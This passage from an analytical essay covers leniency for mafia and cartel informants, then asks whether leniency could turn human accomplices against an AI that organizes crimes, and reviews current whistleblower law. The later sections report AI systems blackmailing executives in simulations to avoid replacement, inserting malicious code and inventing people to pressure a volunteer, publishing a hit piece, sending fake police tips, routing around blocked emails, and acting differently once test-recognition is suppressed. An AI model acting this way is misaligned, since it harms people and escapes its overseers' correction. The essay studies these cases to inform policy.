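Suppose the soldier's penalty is 10, he has an even chance of conviction if he stays silent, and retaliation would reduce his payoff by 5. The trial itself reduces his payoff by between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The boss's penalty is 20, and the soldier's testimony raises the boss's chance of conviction by 30 percentage points, which raises his expected penalty by 6.

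But leniency also saves the boss money. He has to pay the soldier enough to cover the risks of the job, and a soldier who knows he can make a deal with prosecutors will work for less. The table shows both effects for each crime that the authorities investigate:

| Offer to the soldier | Soldiers who testify | Added penalty for the boss | Boss's saving on pay | Net cost to the boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
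| No discount | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% off the sentence | 60% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Full immunity | All | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Full immunity and a reward of 2 | All | 6.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |

The 60 percent discount deters the most crime in this example. More generous offers persuade more soldiers to testify, but they also give a better deal to those who would have testified anyway. The boss is better off with the reward than with no program.

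Stronger retaliation calls for a larger offer. If the soldier would lose 12 from retaliation instead of 5, the best offer becomes full immunity and a reward of 3. A protection program that brings the loss back down to 5 would make the 60 percent discount sufficient again. The boss can do the opposite by punishing one informer harshly, which may frighten others into silence.

### Murders and prosecutions after 1991

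Murders are much harder to hide than cartels, so changes in the murder rate avoid the main problem with evidence on antitrust leniency. Mafia murders in Italy rose until 1991, when the police recorded 719, and fell to 119 in 2007. Acconcia and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Naples, Caserta, Catania and Reggio Calabria, where different mafias operate, so the end of a single gang war cannot explain it. Robberies of banks and post offices, by contrast, increased during the 1990s.

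The fall in violence was real, but it is hard to say how much leniency contributed. Governments tend to pass leniency laws when violence is at its worst, and it may then decline anyway. The decree that offered leniency also increased penalties. After the Mafia murdered Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in 1992, the government sent troops to Sicily and imposed harsher prison conditions on mafia bosses. The law applied to the whole country at once, so no region can serve as a comparison. The mafia may also kill fewer people while still extorting money from as many shops as before.

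The prosecution figures are more closely tied to what witnesses do. In Italy the police normally report crimes to prosecutors, but mafia witnesses speak to prosecutors directly. If their testimony leads to new cases, the ratio of prosecutions to police reports should rise. This ratio jumped in 1992 for the crime of mafia association and later reached about 2, while it stayed around 1 for ordinary criminal association, whose members were not eligible for the discount.

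Acconcia and colleagues then compared the trends within provinces from 1993 to 2005. In the four southern regions with the most mafia activity, the ratio rose by 0.116 a year for mafia cases and 0.029 for ordinary ones, or about 1.4 and 0.35 over twelve years. But the provincial data begin two years after the law, so they cannot show whether the trend began before it. Prosecutors may also have moved staff to mafia cases.

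The study also found that fewer members agreed to testify where courts acquitted more mafia defendants, a link that was statistically significant between 2000 and 2007 in the ten judicial districts with the strongest mafia presence. Causation could partly run the other way, since more witnesses should mean fewer acquittals, so the researchers used earlier convictions of corrupt officials to help predict acquittals. The resulting estimate implies that a 10-percentage-point rise in the acquittal rate reduces the number of new witnesses in a district by about 2.6 a year. However, Acconcia and colleagues point out elsewhere that corrupt officials can help a mafia take revenge, so corruption may discourage witnesses directly as well as through acquittals.

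### Limiting what each member knows

The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, has been especially hard to break. At the end of 2008, only 95 of the 833 mafia witnesses in the protection program were former members of the 'Ndrangheta, although the group is very large for the region's population. It recruits through blood ties, so a member who testifies usually has to accuse his relatives. It also contains a secret inner society, the Santa, whose members build connections with officials. Ordinary soldiers do not know who belongs to the Santa, so they cannot betray its members. This gives the bosses some protection against leniency, although the Santa is older than the 1991 law and so did not begin as a response to it.

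*Criminal Networks, Market Externalities and Optimal Leniency* (Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti, 2018) shows why it is useful for dealers to know little about each other. In its model, one supplier sells drugs through two local dealers. Suppose a dealer who stays silent has a 20 percent chance of being convicted. If the dealers know a lot about each other, testimony from one raises the other's chance of conviction to 70 percent. If both testify, each has an even chance of full immunity, so each expects half of the full penalty. Each dealer therefore does better by talking, whatever the other does.

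If two dealers know little about each other, testimony from one might raise the other's risk to only 30 percent. A dealer who expects the other to talk is better off staying silent, because testifying too would mean a 50 percent chance of the full penalty. One dealer may still talk, but the state cannot get both to talk, even by offering full immunity to the first who does. Leniency may increase the supply of drugs when dealers know little about each other and the police are effective. It reduces the penalty that dealers expect for each extra sale, so the supplier can sell more through them.

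The Colombian drug cartels of Medellín and Cali had strict hierarchies, which made them vulnerable once the authorities identified them. By 2017, looser networks made up 30 to 40 percent of organized crime groups in the EU, according to an estimate by the EU police agency Europol that Immordino and colleagues cite. The economists suggest that such networks are harder to fight, which may help explain their growth. Their paper *Optimal Leniency and the Organization Design of Group Delinquency* (2018) also treats a group's structure as developing together with leniency policy.

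None of this establishes that leniency caused the change. Limiting what members know helps protect a group from wiretaps and undercover police. Drug dealing is also easy to enter, which favors small independent groups. The drug model leaves out retaliation. A loose network may be worse than a clan at finding and punishing informers, which would make its members more willing to talk about what little they know.

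### Should the organizer qualify?

Italian prosecutors mainly wanted soldiers to testify against bosses. In a cartel, though, the firm that organized the scheme might confess first and leave the firms it recruited to pay the fines. The United States therefore denies leniency to a firm that coerced others or was clearly the cartel's leader, although a firm that shared the leadership can still qualify. Under its 1996 notice, the EU denied its largest discounts on fines to any firm that had started the cartel or played a decisive role in it. Since 2002, only firms that coerced others have been ineligible for immunity.

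The moral case for excluding ringleaders from leniency is that they are usually the most to blame and should not go free while a firm they pressured into joining pays. Exclusion may also discourage firms from starting cartels. Suppose two firms each face a fine of 100, and the follower's evidence would convict the leader 80 percent of the time. If both can apply for leniency after a raid, they race to confess and each expects to pay 50. If the leader is ineligible, it expects to pay 80, so it has more reason not to start the cartel.

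But the follower now expects to pay nothing, which makes it easier to recruit. Together, the two firms expect to pay 80 instead of 100. If the leader takes a larger share of the profits in return for its greater risk, both can be better off than under a program open to everyone.

Excluding ringleaders from leniency can also discourage confessions. *Ringleader Discrimination in Leniency Policies* (Charistos, 2019) describes a model by Chen, Ghosh and Ross in which exclusion may make cartels rarer or more common, but makes those that form less likely to confess. The leader has no reason to report, so the follower no longer has to fear that it will. The authority may also lose its best witness, since the leader often knows the most. The paper cites another model in which exclusion can help if the firms hold similar evidence, because losing the leader's testimony then matters less.

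In Charistos's preliminary model, a leader that is never eligible for immunity has less reason to cheat on the cartel, because it cannot undercut its partner and gain immunity by reporting at the same time. Charistos proposes letting ringleaders receive immunity if they report before an investigation, but not afterward. Leaders could still betray the cartel while it was secret, but would face a heavier penalty if they waited for a raid. In the model, this policy does at least as well as treating all firms equally.

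Excluding ringleaders from leniency may also make them easier to trust. A firm that gives up its chance of immunity by organizing the cartel shows its partners that it does not plan to report them. Similarly, each member of a Camorra firing squad gives the others evidence against himself.

Clemens and Rau (2019), in *Do discriminatory leniency policies fight hard‐core cartels?*, tested excluding ringleaders from leniency in an experiment with 156 volunteers at the University of Düsseldorf. Participants became ringleaders by opening a chat with their rivals. The authority had a 15 percent chance of finding a cartel on its own.

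| Rule | Rate of cartel formation |
|---|---|
| No leniency | 82% |
| Leniency for any firm | 63% |
| Leniency for all but the leaders, with at most two leaders | 80% |
| Leniency for all but the leaders, with no limit on leaders | 86% |

Excluding leaders removed most or all of the benefit of leniency. The participants' messages support the trust-based explanation. One participant complained that a partner never opened the chat and might be planning to report the others. Another suggested that trust would grow if that partner opened it too.

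Each rule was tested on only about 39 people, so the difference between 80 and 86 percent could easily be chance. Opening a chat is also a much milder form of leadership than threatening a rival, so the experiment provides little evidence about firms that coerce others. In their earlier experiment, Bigoni and colleagues found that excluding a ringleader from leniency did not affect how many cartels formed, but prices rose. Neither experiment supports the idea that exclusion deters cartels.

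### Which firms confess

*Who Blows the Whistle on Cartels?* (Jiménez, Ojeda-Cabral and Ordóñez-de-Haro, 2023) studied 683 corporate groups in 132 cartels that the European Commission penalized between 1996 and 2020. The Commission had identified about 40 of these groups as ringleaders. Ringleaders were less likely than other members to confess first, but more likely to confess once another member had. Higher expected fines made most firms more likely to confess, but Hinloopen and colleagues note that they made ringleaders less likely to do so.

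The rules may explain much of this pattern. About 31 of the 40 ringleaders were in cases under the 1996 notice, which offered them only the smaller discounts. They had little to gain by confessing first, and less than by cooperating once the cartel had been exposed. Higher fines would also discourage them from confessing first. If a firm has a 20 percent chance of being caught and can get 30 percent off a fine of €100 million, confessing costs it €50 million more on average than staying silent, and doubling the fine doubles that difference.

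The data may also exaggerate the difference between ringleaders and other firms. The Commission relies heavily on confessions to learn who led a cartel, and the first firm to confess has a strong incentive to blame another. Jiménez and colleagues also measure expected fines by the fines set before any leniency discount, and the Commission can increase those fines for ringleaders.

In the United States, cartel leaders seem to have been more likely than other firms to report the cartel and receive immunity, despite the rule against giving leaders immunity. Marvão found this in an analysis of 799 cartels from 1984 to 2009, summarized in FREE Policy Briefs. She counted a firm as a leader if the Justice Department had named it as one or if it had acted as the cartel's "disciplinarian/bully". The rule excludes only a firm that was clearly the leader, so some of these firms may have qualified because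 they shared that role with others. Prosecutors who need a well-informed witness may also interpret the rule generously.

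## Whether leniency could turn human accomplices against an AI

Unlike a cartel's ringleader, an AI system that organized a crime could not go to prison or bargain with prosecutors to avoid it, so any offer of leniency would have to go to the people who had helped it. If the AI relied on their guilt to keep them quiet, the offer might free them to report it.

That idea depends on several steps: an AI leads people into crimes, their guilt keeps them silent, leniency persuades some of them to report, and their reports allow somebody to stop the AI. There is evidence for parts of the first step, but the rest is inference from how human accomplices behave and how AI models act in tests.

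### Hiring and pressure in the real world

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, already hire people. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets them post jobs and pay whoever does the work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the site's own count. Much of the work is harmless. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions jobs counting pigeons and playing badminton, and an agent at a convention that paid somebody to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

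Some jobs on the site look criminal. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 job posts visible there on February 20. Its screening rules flagged 52 posts, one of them wrongly, for problems such as account fraud and impersonation. At least 99 posts came through channels built for software, though people can use those too. The study found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of agents posting jobs that nobody had approved.

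An agent has also put pressure on someone outside a test. In February 2026 the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected computer code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He thought it unlikely that anybody had told the agent to do it. According to a follow-up post on The Shamblog, the person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. The agent had no crime of Shambaugh's that it could threaten to reveal.

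The closest example of an AI encouraging a crime dates from 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen and it replied, "That's very wise" (Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). Police later arrested him on royal grounds with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But Chail already intended to kill her, and the chatbot did not threaten him.

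### What models have done in tests

In July 2026 a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached people who had not agreed to take part. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by AI agents at a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. The most serious came from an agent running on Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people who pressed a real volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it cannot yet tell how far the agent believed the exercise was fictional.

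IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) reports that in another test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police invented information about an unsolved murder. An AI that threatened to report someone could therefore carry out the threat. But police who know that models invent tips have reason to doubt later tips from them.

The evidence on blackmail comes from simulations. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models, each model managed email for a fictional company. The model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately made blackmail look like the only way for the model to achieve its goal.

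Newer models do much better on this test. Heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains why a perfect score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the internal signals it uses to recognize a test.

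Lynch and colleagues also describe a simulation in which a model got an employee to act for it. Claude Opus 4.5 found evidence that its fictional employer was about to publish a misleading safety claim. After managers dismissed the concern and the company's systems blocked its emails to outsiders, the model gave the evidence to a hesitant employee named Jenny. It then helped her write a question about the evidence, which she posted in a chat channel shared with researchers at other organizations. The model persuaded her without threats and warned her that she could lose her job. The simulation shows what a model may try, but because another AI played Jenny, it doesn't show how a real employee would respond.

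No AI in these cases led someone into a crime and then used that crime to keep the person quiet. The blackmailed executive had not broken the law, so an offer of immunity would not have helped him.

### Five accomplices

Suppose five people have knowingly helped an AI commit crimes, and one confession would convict them all. A helper who stays silent escapes only if the police don't discover the crimes on their own and none of the other four confesses. If the police have a 20 percent chance of discovering the crimes and each of the other four has a 10 percent chance of confessing, the silent helper's chance of escaping is 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or 52.5 percent, and the risk of exposure is 47.5 percent.

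With a full penalty of 10, a helper who stays silent expects a penalty of 4.75, compared with 2 for someone who has no partners to fear. If everyone who confesses receives immunity, confessing is the better choice as long as retaliation and lost income total less than 4.75. Under a first-in rule, a helper who confesses has an 82 percent chance of being first and expects a penalty of 1.8, so confessing is better only if retaliation and lost income total less than about 2.9.

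The table shows how this changes with the size of the network. The last column assumes a first-in rule and a loss of 3 from retaliation and lost income.

| Helpers | Risk of exposure if each of the others has a 10% chance of confessing | Chance of each of the others confessing at which confession pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 33% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 11% |
| 10 | 69% | 5% |
| 20 | 89% | 2.5% |

A large network is therefore fragile. With twenty helpers, each has reason to confess if any given partner has even a one-in-forty chance of confessing.

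These figures assume that the helpers decide independently. If the other four would all react to the same news story, with a 10 percent chance that they all confess and a 90 percent chance that none do, the risk of exposure falls from 47.5 to 28 percent.

They also assume that each helper can incriminate the rest. The essay *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated* argues that an AI could hire many people, none of whom knew the full plan. If the helpers are strangers and a confession exposes only the AI and the person who confesses, each helper's risk stays at 20 percent. A helper who stays silent then expects to lose only 2, so one who would lose 3 by confessing keeps quiet.

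The AI gets less protection from this than its helpers do, because any of them can still report it. If each of the five has a 10 percent chance of confessing, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. The AI's records may then lead investigators to the others. Krook notes that a court can order chat logs to be preserved. Helpers who understood this would have reason to fear one another's confessions even if they had never met.

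### A ringleader that cannot go to prison

Under current law an AI cannot commit a crime, because it is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind. As Krook explains, a person who knowingly carries out a crime for an AI can still be convicted. The law therefore punishes the human helper and spares the AI that organized the crime, which is the opposite of Basu's proposal for bribes. An AI could report a disobedient helper without legal risk to itself.

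An AI that reports a human helper might still be shut down as a result. In Anthropic's simulations, models misbehaved when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the fictional company's plans, but almost never otherwise. The prospect of a shutdown can therefore change what some models do, whether or not they fear it in any human sense. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) argues from these results that the law should create incentives for AI systems themselves. If reporting a helper would also expose the AI, its threat to report becomes less credible.

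But shutting down an AI may be difficult. Shambaugh points out that no company centrally controlled agents like the one that attacked him, because they ran on their owners' personal computers. If other copies keep running, the helper may gain immunity by confessing without stopping the crimes.

Often there will also be a person behind the AI. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, warns that describing AI models as if they were people obscures the responsibility of those who build and use them. The public is already debating who should answer for break-ins by AI agents, as PBS News reports in *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). If a criminal is using the agent to recruit helpers, the helpers can testify against that criminal, who can go to prison, so leniency works much as it does in other organized crime.

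A user who never intended a crime is a harder case. Krook imagines someone who asks an agent to make a lot of money and discovers weeks later that it has hired people and built an illegal pyramid scheme. That user may be the first person to notice the scheme and the one best able to stop it, but may fear that nobody will believe the story. Immunity for users who report promptly could be more useful than immunity for any of the hired helpers, but it would also tempt a user who had ordered the scheme to feign surprise.

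An AI can also be an unreliable accomplice. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failed company wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 altered company records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In at least one other run, it used the founder's laptop to warn his lawyer and investors. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse such requests rather than inform on the user. Still, someone who commits fraud with an AI's help has to consider that it might report the fraud, and a smaller fine or a threat of prison would not directly affect how likely that is.

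### Shame and danger

A helper with immunity no longer has to fear prison if the AI gives the police evidence against them. But the AI could still send that evidence to the helper's family or employer.

Suppose a helper would lose 4 from the shame of public exposure, and the AI would publish its evidence if it learned of a confession. Immunity reduces the loss from confessing from 14 to 4. A helper with no partners still does better by staying silent, because a 20 percent chance of losing 14 is an expected loss of only 2.8. In the five-person network, the expected loss is 6.7 from silence and 5.8 from confessing under a first-in rule, so the helper confesses. Confidential reporting could also persuade the lone helper to confess. If it halved the chance that the AI found out, the expected loss from shame would fall to 2, below the 2.8 from silence.

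An AI could also invent evidence. Shambaugh worried about blackmail with false accusations and generated pictures, which even people who had done nothing wrong would have no defense against. Immunity for real crimes does not protect helpers from false accusations. Police would have to examine an AI's accusations skeptically and tell helpers beforehand that they would.

People who fear violence, such as mafia witnesses, have to believe that the state can protect them before they will confess. Suppose a helper fears an attack that would mean a loss of 20. If the helper thinks protection has a 30 percent chance of failing, this adds 6 to the expected loss from confessing, which is more than the helper would lose by staying silent in the five-person network. If the chance is 10 percent, it adds only 2, and the helper confesses even under a first-in rule.

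An AI would need machines or other people to hurt anyone physically, and the retaliation against Shambaugh was an attack on his reputation. But a helper's decision depends on what they believe the AI can do. Someone who thinks it can read police email will not report it by email, even if email is safe. Authorities might have to offer to meet in person and explain what they know about the AI's abilities.

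Anyone offering leniency to an AI's human accomplices would have one advantage over prosecutors in mafia cases. After a mafia member testifies, relatives and associates of the accused can take revenge for years. An AI that has been completely shut down cannot retaliate, although people who worked for it still could. The most dangerous time for an accomplice who reports the AI may therefore be before the shutdown, and a promise to act quickly could matter as much as long-term protection.

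### Helpers who do not know whom they work for

A person who doesn't know that an AI is involved cannot report it. Of the 303 job posts that Mehta and Deshkumar studied, 300 labeled the poster as human, including all 99 that came through software channels. Workers had "no reliable signal" of whether they were dealing with a person.

Some helpers won't know about the crime, and Krook applies the old legal principle of the innocent agent to them. In one English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the man of murder but not his wife. Someone an AI tricks into helping with a crime has probably not committed one, so the AI cannot use guilt to keep that person silent.

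Leniency would affect helpers differently depending on what they knew:

| What the helper knows | Probable guilt | What leniency could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the crime nor the AI | None | Little, because the helper has nothing to confess |
| Suspects a crime but avoids asking | Uncertain | Removes the risk of asking for advice or reporting the suspicion |
| Knows of the crime but thinks the organizer is human | Guilty | Produces evidence that may lead investigators to the AI |
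| Knows of the crime and the AI | Guilty | Exposes both |

An offer of leniency addressed only to people who worked for an AI would miss the helpers who thought they were working for a person. It would be better to forgive the crime in return for records of messages and payments, and let investigators work out who or what sent them.

Krook proposes that helpers should sometimes be liable even without criminal intent, if the risk was common knowledge. That might make people more careful about accepting strange jobs, but it could also give an AI power over people it had deceived. A helper who realizes the truth can now go to the police without admitting to a crime. Under strict liability, the same person might have to confess to one, and would need immunity before it was safe to speak.

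### How the offer could help the AI

A person who knows about leniency beforehand may be more willing to help. Suppose an AI offers someone a criminal job that pays 1.5. The police have a 20 percent chance of discovering it, which makes the expected penalty 2, so the person refuses. If the law promises immunity and the harm from retaliation for reporting would be 1, the person can take the job, report it and come out 0.5 ahead. The AI can also pay less, as the mafia boss could in the Italian model.

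Two firms considering a cartel foresee that one of them would confess, so they decide not to collude. An AI might still collude with a human helper if the helper would finish the work before a report could do any damage. Leniency is therefore more likely to deter long projects, which a confession can interrupt, than single errands.

A first-in rule reduces this danger if helpers know they have partners. When all five expect one another to confess, each has a one-in-five chance of immunity and an expected penalty of 8. But a helper who believes nobody else is involved expects to be first, so the offer works like immunity for everyone.

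The state could also confiscate the pay of helpers who confess. Taking the job and reporting it would then bring a loss of 1 instead of a gain. But confiscation contributes to a second problem. Leniency can make the AI's promise to pay more believable.

Helpers have good reason to doubt such promises. On RentAHuman, 35 of the 37 jobs marked as completed had no recorded hires. Mehta and Deshkumar considered this consistent with posters taking the work and disappearing. One of the researchers did a harmless job as a test and was never paid. The site holds payments until a job is complete, which should reduce the risk, but no court would enforce payment for a crime.

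Suppose the job pays 3 and the AI refuses to pay after the helper has done it. The helper's choices are:

| The helper's situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, no leniency | 11 | 2 | Silence |
| Unpaid, full immunity | 1 | 2 | Report |
| Paid, full immunity, pay confiscated | 4 | 2.6 | Silence |

Without leniency, the AI can safely ignore a helper it has cheated. With leniency, the helper can credibly threaten to report unless the AI pays, and will keep quiet once it has. The helper can therefore use the evidence to enforce the deal, as in Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model of bribery. The threat works only on an AI that changes its behavior to avoid exposure or shutdown, or on a person behind it who wants to avoid prison. Unfortunately, leniency also has the best chance of deterring the crime in these cases.

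The five-person network is less vulnerable to this problem. Under a first-in rule, even a paid helper there expects to lose 6.2 by staying silent and 5.8 by confessing, so the helper reports anyway and the AI gains little by paying. The danger is greatest with a single helper, who has no partners who might report first.

A reward could persuade even the paid lone helper to report. In this example, the reward would have to exceed 1.4, or 7 if the job had paid 10. Spagnolo proposes funding rewards from the other offenders' fines, but that fails if the only other offender is an AI. Unless a user or developer is liable, the public would have to fund the reward.

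Rewards would also be unusually easy to abuse. Someone could secretly set up an AI agent, let it "recruit" them, report it and keep the whole reward. By comparison, two people who stage a bribe to collect a reward have to trust each other, and one of them usually has to pay a fine. Before paying a reward, authorities would have to establish that the informant did not control the AI. That could be hard, as the anonymity of MJ Rathbun's operator suggests.

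### An amnesty afterward

An unexpected amnesty would avoid both problems. People deciding whether to help the AI would still face the full expected penalty, and a cheated helper could not use the promise of immunity to demand payment.

Suppose the police discover an AI's crimes and announce that anyone who worked for it has 30 days to report without punishment. The helpers also learn from the announcement that investigators are close. If this raises the chance that the police will identify them without a confession from 20 to 50 percent, the risk of exposure in the five-person network rises from 47.5 to 67 percent, even if each helper still thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that any given partner will confess. The expected loss from staying silent is now 6.7. A helper who would lose 3 by reporting, through retaliation and lost income, now has a strong reason to report, even if they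 would narrowly have chosen silence under a first-in rule.

The amnesty can cover everyone who comes forward, not just the first person. Letting off everyone who confesses is dangerous when people know about it before they commit the crime, but here the crimes have already happened, and the aim is to stop the AI and find everyone it used.

The main weakness of offering an amnesty to a particular AI's helpers is that the police have to know about the AI first. By contrast, leniency announced in advance can prompt the first report of an AI that nobody suspected. The government could instead declare a general amnesty for anyone who had ever helped an AI commit a crime, but without signs of an investigation, helpers would have little new reason to fear staying silent.

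An amnesty also works best once, because people who expect another one are more willing to take part. The person in the earlier example would lose 2 on average by taking a job and staying silent, but only 1 by reporting with immunity. If that person thinks there is an even chance of a future amnesty, the expected loss falls to 1.5, and jobs paying between 1.5 and 2 become worth taking. A government that published a plan for such amnesties would lose much of the surprise.

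Combining the two policies could also weaken both. A first-in rule might lead one helper to confess, and an amnesty might then lead the rest to do the same. But if helpers expected an amnesty as soon as somebody confessed, they could safely wait for someone else to do it. To discourage waiting, the government would have to offer later confessors clearly worse terms than the first, such as a reduced sentence instead of full immunity, and helpers would have to believe that it would not later pardon everyone.

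## Legal offers to an AI's accomplices and proposed bargains with the AI

No government appears to have offered leniency or an amnesty specifically to people who helped an AI commit crimes. A helper who wants to confess has to rely on rules that lawmakers wrote for people who help other people commit crimes. Some researchers propose making an offer to the AI itself.

### What prosecutors can offer today

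Suppose a man in the United States runs paid errands for an AI agent, realizes he is moving stolen money, and carries on. If he later decides to confess, his lawyer might first describe the evidence to a federal prosecutor without naming him. The prosecutor could agree not to charge him in return for his help, or ask him to plead guilty and recommend a shorter sentence. A prosecutor can also ask a court to compel his testimony under a grant of immunity. The government then cannot use that testimony, or any evidence it leads to, to convict him. But it can still prosecute him with evidence from other sources, and his victims can still sue.

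These offers depend on the prosecutor's judgment, so the helper cannot be sure what penalty he will face after he confesses. In the earlier examples, a lone helper who stays silent expects to lose 2 out of a full penalty of 10. If he sees a 30 percent chance that the talks will fail and end in his conviction, he expects to lose 3 by confessing, even without retaliation.

The wording of the law may also limit the leniency a helper can get. A federal judge can go below a mandatory minimum sentence if the prosecutor requests it and the defendant has given substantial help against "another person who has committed an offense". A helper who can lead the police to the agent's owner or to other helpers meets this second condition, but one who can expose only the AI may not, because an AI is not a person. Prosecutors could still decline to charge him, and judges have more freedom when no minimum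 sentence applies.

Antitrust leniency is more predictable, but it covers only cartels. A sales manager who knowingly used an AI agent to fix prices with rivals could apply for it, but someone moving stolen money could not. It is unclear whether a company would count as the ringleader if its AI agent had organized the cartel.

Some people who took part in a scheme can still collect whistleblower rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US securities law, can pay participants in a violation but may reduce the reward depending on their guilt. Under the False Claims Act, a court can cut the share of someone who planned and started the fraud. In both programs, a person convicted of a crime for their part in the scheme gets nothing, and a reward doesn't give immunity from prosecution. A guilty helper would therefore want a promise from prosecutors before applying for a reward.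 Both programs pay a share of what the government collects, so there may be no reward if nobody can find the AI's owner.

### Laws for AI whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. According to the text published by FindLaw, these companies may not punish "covered employees" for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this definition could cover a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion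 of Whistleblower Protections*.

A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* lists the kinds of incident that count, including an AI acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An AI that blackmailed its helpers might fit that description, but its crimes would rarely be large enough. An older California law protects any employee who reports a legal violation of any size to the government.

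Neither law prevents the state from prosecuting an employee who helped commit the crime. The employer could also fire the employee for the crime if it proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so even without the report.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report any violation of federal law committed in developing or using AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger". Under the bill, anyone in business who pays for work is an employer, so the term might even cover a person whose agent hired workers through a site like RentAHuman. The bill's remedies are reinstatement, double back pay and damages. A man who reports an agent for paying him to move stolen money has little use for reinstatement, and the bill offers him neither immunity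 nor a reward.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest American proposal, mainly because it covers dangers that are not yet illegal. That would help an honest engineer who fears that a model is unsafe. An accomplice has a different problem, because he would be reporting a crime he took part in.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had passed versions of that bill. It is unclear whether the final law will include the amendment. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning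 for Grassley's bill in October. Congress could also weaken California's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, volunteers, and whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. The EU's AI Act was due to extend the directive to reports of violations of the act from August 2026. The directive protects people from liability for disclosing information, but not for other crimes they committed.

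### What a new rule would have to settle

A leniency rule for an AI's accomplices would have to define who qualifies. Since many helpers will not know whether they worked for an AI, the rule could cover anyone who took instructions or payment through an online account and did not know who controlled it. That would also cover some people who had worked for ordinary criminals, but the state gains from their evidence too.

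The rule would also have to specify what a helper must hand over. Cartel authorities want proof of an agreement that will convict the other members. Here there may be nobody to convict, and finding and stopping the AI is more urgent, so messages, account names, payment records and passwords could matter more than testimony. Immunity should therefore depend on giving investigators these records promptly. The agency receiving them also needs the power to act. LawAI notes that the California office that collects companies' incident reports has no clear power to make those companies change their behavior.

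Excluding organizers from leniency is easier to justify here than in a cartel, because the AI may have done most of the organizing and the human helpers could all still qualify. The agent's owner is a harder case, because the owner may have planned the crimes or, as in Krook's example, discovered them weeks later. A reasonable compromise would be to give full immunity to an owner who stops the agent and reports it soon after discovering a crime, and a reduced sentence to one who planned the crime but helps to end it.

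How much an owner has to fear depends on liability law. The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating whoever deploys an AI as if they had committed its acts themselves. If a crime required intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. OpenAI would then be responsible for hacking Hugging Face, whose systems an OpenAI model broke into during a test. One critic replied that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay the medical bills but should not face the same charges as someone who attacks a person on purpose.

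Strict liability for owners would give a helper somebody to testify against, and perhaps a fine large enough to pay for a reward. But an owner who discovered that an agent had hired people to commit crimes would share their guilt, even if blameless until then, and would have a reason to help keep them quiet. Strict liability would therefore work better with leniency for owners who report promptly.

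Lawsuits could discourage helpers from confessing even if the state forgave them. Suppose a helper earned $500 from a fraud that cost its victims $50,000, and he could be liable for the full loss. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, he expects to pay $10,000 if he stays silent and $50,000 if he confesses. To remove this reason for silence, the law would have to cap his damages below $10,000 if he confesses. A cap equal to his $500 fee would be low enough, but the victims would then need another source of compensation, such as the AI agent's owner or a public fund.

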